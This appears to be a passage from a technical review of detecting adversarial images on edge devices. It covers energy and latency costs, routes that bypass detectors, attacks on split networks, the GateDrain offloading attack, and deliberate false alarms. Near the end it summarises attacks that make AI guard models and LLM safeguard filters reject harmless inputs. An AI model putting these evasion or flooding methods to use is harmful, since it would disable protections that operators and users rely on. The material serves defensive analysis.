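The energy needed to send an image also depends on the radio. *SnapPix* (2025), a paper on compressing images inside the camera sensor, uses a figure of 43 picojoules per 8-bit pixel for passive Wi-Fi, which sends data about 10 metres by reflecting an existing signal. Its figure for LoRa, a long-range radio standard for sensors, is 7.4 microjoules per pixel over more than 100 metres, about 170,000 times as much.

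A measured value lies between them. *A Miniaturized Wi-Fi HaLow-Based Wireless Imaging Transfer System for Capsule Endoscopy* (2026) describes a camera that patients swallow, with a radio that uses a low-power form of Wi-Fi. Sending a one-megabit frame takes 83 ms and 20.7 mJ, or 166 nJ per byte.

For comparison, RobustEdge's detection uses about 8 nanojoules per 8-bit colour value on the simulated chip and 207 on the Pi. The table gives break-even attack shares for uncompressed images.

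| Link | Energy to send 8 bits | Simulated chip | Raspberry Pi |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passive Wi-Fi | 43 pJ | Never | Never |
| Low-power Wi-Fi in the capsule | 166 nJ | 5% | Never |
| Wi-Fi in RobustEdge's simulation | 2.2 µJ | 0.35% | 9% |
| Long-range LoRa | 7.4 µJ | 0.1% | 3% |

Compressing the images would raise all these shares. RobustEdge's Wi-Fi figure is high because each transmission has a fixed overhead, which is large relative to a very small image. This makes the overhead of detection look small in comparison.

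Measurements on low-power hardware suggest that detection can use little enough energy to be worthwhile, though none of them involve an adversarial detector. According to *On-Device Inference versus Wireless Streaming* (2025), a wearable heart monitor with a built-in neural-network accelerator used 13 to 31 times as much power to stream its signals over Bluetooth as to analyse them itself. A detector with the same ratio would save as much energy as it used if it blocked 3% to 8% of the data.

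*An Energy-Proportional Multimodal and Context-Aware Vision IoT Node* (2026) reports that running a million-weight network on a 256-by-256-pixel image took 8.8 mJ and 82.7 milliseconds. Capturing the image took another 8.3 mJ, which a detector cannot save because it needs the image first. RobustEdge's simulated chip would need about 1.5 mJ for an image of that size. Other small devices use far more energy. *Energy Overhead in Sensor Nodes* (2025) measured 52 to 69 microwatt-hours (about 190 to 250 mJ) for one image classification on a sensor node.

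### Waiting for an answer

Detection delays every image that passes, because the device must check the image before sending it. In RobustEdge, the chip can check one image while the radio sends another from a queue that holds about ten. As long as checking is faster than sending, detection doesn't reduce the number of images sent per second.

The wait matters more on slower networks. Sharma and colleagues measured a median round trip of 22 milliseconds to a nearby data centre over Wi-Fi and 5G, with slow cases taking 55 to 65 milliseconds. *Offload or Overload* (2026) reports that Wi-Fi alone can add a few milliseconds on an idle network and tens of milliseconds on a busy one. Other connections are much slower. In *Multi-modal video data-pipelines for machine learning with minimal human supervision* (2025), frames from a phone camera went through a relay to a remote graphics card, and network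 delay limited the system to two or three frames per second.

In a system that slow, even the 26 milliseconds EdgeShield takes on an M2 would hardly be noticeable. The delay matters more in the emergency-braking system that Sharma and colleagues simulated. The car's camera takes a picture every 100 milliseconds, and the answer should arrive before the next one. YOLO11x takes 29 milliseconds in the cloud, so with a median round trip the answer takes 51 milliseconds, or 77 with EdgeShield. With a slow round trip of 65 milliseconds, EdgeShield raises the total from 94 to 120 milliseconds, which misses the deadline. PatchBlock would always miss it, because it takes 0.2 to 0.3 seconds on a Jetson.

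## Images that avoid the detector and attacks that exploit it

The detection rates and energy figures given so far hold only if every image passes through a working detector. Whether that happens depends on where the attacker alters the image.

The detector examines a printed patch because the camera records it as part of the scene. It also examines a perturbed file that a user opens in an app, as long as the app checks stored pictures as well as new photographs. The detector has to check the picture in the form the cloud will receive. If a phone checks the full-size photograph and then shrinks and compresses it, the cloud classifier gets a version that the detector never processed.

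Attackers can avoid the detector at the other three entry points.

| Where the attacker acts | Does the detector check the altered image? | What could close the gap |
|---|---|---|
| In front of the camera | Yes | No gap |
| In a stored file | Yes, if the app checks stored files | Checking every file just before sending |
| Between the device and the cloud | No | Tamper-proof encryption or a check on arrival |
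| On a device the attacker controls | Only if the attacker leaves the detector running | Protected hardware or a check on arrival |
| At the cloud service itself | No | Accepting only registered devices or a check on arrival |

### How the cloud could know that a check took place

An image that reaches the server looks the same whether or not a detector has checked it. To tell the difference, the server would need proof from the device, which could work like this:

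1. The server sends the device a fresh random number.
2. Protected code on the device runs the detector on the exact file it is about to send.
3. If the image passes, the code signs the file and the random number with a secret key that other software can't read.
4. The server rejects any image without a valid signature.

The random number stops an attacker from resending an old picture as if it were new. The protected code has to run the detector itself. If it signs any image an app sends it, the signature only shows which device sent the image. The scheme would also exclude customers who submit images from ordinary computers.

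The server could instead run the detector again, since RobustEdge and EdgeShield need only the image. For an image of 224 by 224 pixels, RobustEdge takes about 300 million multiplications, or 2% of the roughly 15 billion that VGG-16 needs. A second check would cover images that were sent directly to the server, skipped the check on the device or were changed in transit. But if the server runs the same detector on every image, the copy on the device adds no protection, and its only benefit is any traffic or energy it saves.

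### Networks split between machines

Standard web encryption stops a router from altering an image unnoticed, but it doesn't help if the connection doesn't use it or if the attacker controls a machine that processes the data. Both problems affect split networks, in which the device runs the classifier's first layers and sends the activations to a server that runs the rest. A detector on the device can check the photograph, but an attacker who changes the activations afterwards doesn't need an adversarial image, so the server has to check the activations it receives.

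Yousefi and Debroy (2026), in *Noise-Aware Misclassification Attack Detection in Collaborative DNN Inference*, built such a check for activations sent over unsecured wireless links. Their attacker intercepts activations and uses them to train a variational autoencoder, a network that compresses its input into a short code and rebuilds the input from it. The attacker then mixes the code z_o of a real input with a target code z_t,

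z_ν = (1 − ν) · z_o + ν · z_t,

and sends the activations rebuilt from the mixture. The attack strength ν runs from 0 to 1. Even at ν = 0, when the attacker mixes in nothing, the attack succeeded 77% to 97% of the time at the earliest split point tested in each of three classifiers. Much of the damage there probably comes from poor rebuilding.

The detector uses a second autoencoder, trained on normal activations. It tends to give manipulated activations unusual codes and reconstruct them poorly, but it does the same with normal activations after a burst of radio interference. In one test, interference raised the false-positive rate of a detector based on these two signs from 0.4% to 30.1%.

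Yousefi and Debroy distinguish interference from an attack by relying on the fact that interference hits only a few values at a time. Suppose the rebuilding errors for five activations are 0.1, 0.2, 0.2, 0.3 and 9.0. The burst in the last value pulls the average up to 1.96, but the median stays at 0.2, and the median distance from it is only 0.1. An attack that changes most of the values would shift both medians. The detector combines them with the two original signs, and a one-class support vector machine, which learns a boundary around normal examples, makes the decision.

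The paper's summary gives an AUC of up to 0.90, but the detailed results vary widely. The table shows the range across five attack strengths for a VGG19 split after layer 20.

| Noise | Classifier accuracy lost to noise | AUC with the noise measures | AUC without them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate | 0.16 points | 0.815–0.857 | 0.348–0.730 |
| Severe | 0.57 points | 0.555–0.853 | 0.314–0.647 |
| Extreme | 8.29 points | 0.465–0.689 | 0.434–0.641 |

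Severe noise hardly affects the classifier but can bring the detector close to chance, depending on the split point. With severe noise and ν = 0.8, the detector's AUC was 0.555 for a split after layer 20 but at least 0.994 for splits after layers 12, 16 and 18.

False alarms are also common. For moderate noise and ν = 0.8, the reported accuracy, balanced accuracy and F-score together imply that the detector flagged about 19% of normal inputs, and that about 60% of the test inputs were adversarial, twice the share the paper states.

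The detector needs a separate autoencoder for each split point and an initial period without attacks to collect training data. It takes 6.5 to 47 milliseconds per input on a server with a graphics card. The attacker in these tests had no access to the detector, so the results do not cover adaptive attacks.

### Recomputing part of a layer

*SHEATH* (Asif, Kazmi and colleagues, 2025) protects a neural network split across several small devices, each of which runs one layer and passes its activations to the next. A trusted device that follows an untrusted one receives the same input and recomputes a few of the untrusted device's filters, for example 5 of 64. If the results differ at all, the trusted device treats the output as corrupted, and a small network estimates what the other 59 filters should have produced.

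Adding strong random noise to 65% of one layer's activations reduced accuracy on handwritten digits from 98.87% to 18.43%, and SHEATH restored it to 97.55%. Accuracy after repair was the same for weaker and stronger noise, presumably because the repair does not use the corrupted output.

When the trusted device recomputed one filter, SHEATH detected noise with 89.8% to 98.6% accuracy, depending on the network. Recomputing three to ten filters was enough for 100% accuracy. These tests used random noise and reversed signs. An attacker who knew which filters the device recomputes could change only the others.

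SHEATH's repair takes longer than recomputing the whole layer. Asif and colleagues, who simulated the devices on a single computer, measured 0.20 seconds for the partial check, another 0.46 for the repair, and 0.28 for recomputing the layer. SHEATH therefore saves time only if fewer than about 16% of inputs need repair, and recomputing the whole layer would give exact results.

SHEATH assumes secure connections and at least one trusted device. It can fail if an attacker controls two devices in a row, because the trusted device then has no clean input. It also can't detect an adversarial photograph, because an honest device processes the photograph correctly and the recomputed filters match. A system would need a separate detector for adversarial photographs.

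The server can also check for attacks on the photograph. Esposito, Magliano and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Based Detection and Classification of Adversarial and Fault-Induced Threats in Split Computing*, trained a small network to classify incoming activations as clean, attacked or damaged by a hardware fault. Telling faults from attacks matters because a faulty device needs a self-test or repair, whereas an attacked image should be rejected.

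In the recommended configuration, the F-score was 97.84% and the check increased the number of operations by 31%. It flagged 4.4% of clean inputs as attacks. The test attack increased the overall size of the activations until the classification changed, so an attack that keeps activations at a normal size might be harder to detect.

### Forcing images into the cloud

Other attackers may want to overload the cloud classifier. In *GateDrain*, Gu, Singh-Smith and colleagues (2026) attacked confidence-based offloading, in which a small model on the device answers when it is confident and sends the image to the cloud when it is not. Unlike an adversarial detector, this confidence check does not try to recognise tampering. But in both cases, a score computed from the image determines whether the device sends it, and an attacker can change that score.

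In their system, the device sends an image if the gap between its two highest class probabilities is below 0.72. If the device assigns 0.85 to "banana" and 0.05 to "toaster", the gap is 0.80 and the device classifies the image itself. If a perturbation changes the probabilities to 0.75 and 0.15, the gap falls to 0.60 and the device sends the image, even though "banana" is still the most likely class.

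PGD with ε = 8/255 raised the share of CIFAR-100 images sent to the cloud from 46.3% to 99.9%. PGD with ε = 1/255 had practically the same effect, while random changes needed ε = 16/255 to reach 91%. RobustEdge might block the 8/255 attack, but Moitra and colleagues did not test it on PGD below 4/255.

The attack also works when the attacker knows less. An attacker who can see only whether the device sent an image, for example from the response time, reached 88.5% with at most 30 random perturbations per image. Adding the same perturbation to every image reached 78.75%. An attacker who can choose the pictures doesn't need to perturb them, because the device sends almost half of ordinary pictures anyway. The chance that it sends at least one of eight random pictures is over 99%.

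### Why a small increase can cause a long delay

The cloud server in the study takes 27.4 milliseconds per image, so it can process about 36.5 images per second. In the main simulation, 50 requests arrive at the devices each second. Normally the devices send about 23 of these to the cloud, using 63% of its capacity. If half of the requests contain perturbed images, the load becomes

25 × 0.46 + 25 × 1 = 36.5 images per second,

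or 100% of capacity, although the total number of requests hasn't changed.

Waiting time rises steeply near that limit. In the simplest queueing model, the average wait is

W = ρ / [μ · (1 − ρ)],

where μ is the number of images the server can process per second and ρ is the share of its capacity in use. The wait is 47 milliseconds at 63% and 364 milliseconds at 93%. Requests arrive in irregular clusters, and a nearly full server has little idle time in which to catch up.

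In the simulation, the 99th-percentile delay for ordinary cloud requests rose from 166 to 1,737 milliseconds, a factor of 10.46. It stopped there because the system queues at most 64 requests and rejects the rest, and 64 images take about 1.75 seconds to process.

This factor applies only to that setting. It was 1.6 at 30 requests per second and 2.7 at 40. At 50, it ranged from 5.2 to 20.3 depending on queue size, and from 2.3 to 12.8 depending on how regularly requests arrived. Gu and colleagues simulated one server that processes one image at a time. A cloud service that adds servers under load might avoid most of the delay, because the average computing time per request only doubled.

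### Filtering images or limiting requests

Gu and colleagues first tried to remove the perturbation before the small model processed the image. They tested twelve settings, including JPEG compression, fewer colour levels, added noise, median filtering and random resizing. Against an attacker unaware of the filter, the best setting lowered the share of images sent from 99.9% to 85.6%. When the attacker took the filter into account, the share was at least 99.8% in all twelve settings. The strongest filters also made the small model less accurate on clean images and caused the device to send more of them.

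Their other defence, Bounded Escalation, limits how much cloud time each user can take, regardless of the image. Each identity can send up to five images in a burst and then about 0.7 per second. The server reserves half of its queue for authenticated users and serves them first. An optional shared limit admits about 15 images per second from all unauthenticated users combined. If the cloud rejects an image, the user gets the small model's answer.

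The table shows results when the attacker spreads requests over 250 identities. Both delay columns give the 99th-percentile delay for legitimate requests that the cloud accepts.

| Defence | Delay, authenticated users | Delay, all legitimate users | Legitimate unauthenticated images rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,738 ms | 1,738 ms | 0.8% |
| Bounded Escalation | 77 ms | 1,600 ms | 2.8% |
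| Bounded Escalation with the shared limit | 72 ms | 85 ms | 52.1% |

The shared limit rejects many legitimate images because it applies equally to them and the attacker's. The attacker sends 25 images per second and legitimate unauthenticated users send about 6. The server can accept only 15 of these 31, so it rejects about half of each group's images. Gu and colleagues estimate that this lowers accuracy for legitimate users from 89.7% to 85.5%, because more of them get the small model's answer. The shared limit therefore suits services that can require most users to log in.

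### Deliberate false alarms

GateDrain suggests a similar attack on a blocking detector, in which the attacker raises the detection score of clean scenes so that the device withholds them. The published tests of RobustEdge and EdgeShield do not cover this attack, so it is only an inference. It should be easier than evading the detector, since the attacker only has to raise one score, without also fooling the cloud classifier.

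EdgeShield looks especially vulnerable because a single strong point triggers it. A sticker with dense, colourful texture might be enough, and most of the adversarial patches it was built to catch would be. A sticker in view of a fixed camera could get every picture blocked until someone removed it. A small sticker would have less effect on RobustEdge, which averages over the whole image. But an attacker who can alter image files could trigger RobustEdge by adding heavy random noise, which it flags about as reliably as PGD attacks.

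An intruder may only need to cause false alarms to evade a security camera. If they wore a patch that triggered the detector, pictures of them would never reach the cloud.

Similar attacks work on other kinds of filter. In *The Boy Who Cried Wolf*, Shi, Zhou and colleagues (2026) attacked guard models, which screen images and text for forbidden content before another model processes them. They made imperceptible changes to harmless pictures so that the guard's internal representation of each picture resembled those of many different unsafe ones. The attack succeeded 78% to 84% of the time on four guard models and did not require knowing what text users would submit with the pictures.

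The attacker needed the guard's weights, and *0%, 45%, or 99%* (2026) reports that only 0.7% to 3.7% of the attacks transferred from one guard to another. Needing the weights would be less of an obstacle with an edge detector, which attackers can often copy from a device they own.

*Bugs in our Pockets* (2021) raised the same concern about software that scans phones for illegal images, warning that people could flood Apple's planned system with harmless pictures that trigger it. In *LLM Safeguard is a Double-Edged Sword* (2024), the attacker hides a short string in a prompt template so that a text filter rejects safe requests.

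Shi and colleagues warn that users frustrated by false alarms may switch the filter off. Similarly, the operator of an edge detector might raise its threshold, which would let more real attacks through even after the false alarms stop.

### What to do with a flagged image

How much damage false alarms do depends on what happens to a flagged image. Lorenz, Kwiatkowska and Fritz (2021), in *Availability Attacks Against Neural Network Certifiers Based on Backdoors*, studied a related problem in systems that fall back on another method when they can't guarantee that a prediction is robust. They give the average cost per input as

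c_total = c_model + a · c_fallback,

where a is the share of inputs that trigger the fallback. An attacker who can raise a makes the system pay for the fallback more often. Lorenz and colleagues estimate that a person takes about 1,000 times as long as a model to classify an input.

Suppose a detector flags 5% of 10,000 daily images and a person needs ten seconds to review each flagged image. The reviews take 83 minutes a day. If an attacker triggers the detector on every image, reviewing one day's images takes 28 hours.

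| Response | After a false alarm | After a real attack | If an attacker triggers alarms on purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discard the image | The user gets no answer | The image never reaches the classifier | The camera stops working |
| Retake the picture | A new picture may pass | A patch is still in the scene, but a fresh photograph removes a perturbation in a file | The user keeps retaking pictures |
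| Send it with a warning | The cloud can still answer | The cloud must detect the attack or withhold its answer | The cloud's extra checks may overload |
| Refer it to a person | The user gets a late answer | The person may recognise the object or the patch | Reviewers fall behind |

Discarding a flagged image works for a face-recognition lock that also accepts a PIN. In a car, it could mean missing a stop sign, so the car should slow down or ask the driver to take over.

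Retaking a flagged image works best when the false alarm has a temporary cause, such as poor light. If false alarms were independent from one shot to the next, one retake would cut a 5% rate to 0.25%, but a patterned wall will probably trigger the detector again. Each retake also gives an attacker another chance to get past the detector.

Sending the image with a warning saves no traffic, but it lets the cloud run a larger detector or a more robust classifier on the few flagged images. An attacker could then overload this slower check with false alarms. *AdVersarial* (2018), a paper on ad blockers that recognise advertisements by their appearance, makes a similar objection to putting an imperfect filter in front of a second check, because attackers can exploit the filter's false positives to trigger that check.

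The operator could limit how many flagged images each device can send to the cloud or to a person, as Bounded Escalation does for offloaded images. This would prevent one camera with a sticker in view from using up the capacity that all the devices share. However, once that camera reached its limit, the system would have to discard any further flagged images from it, including real attacks that someone might want to investigate.
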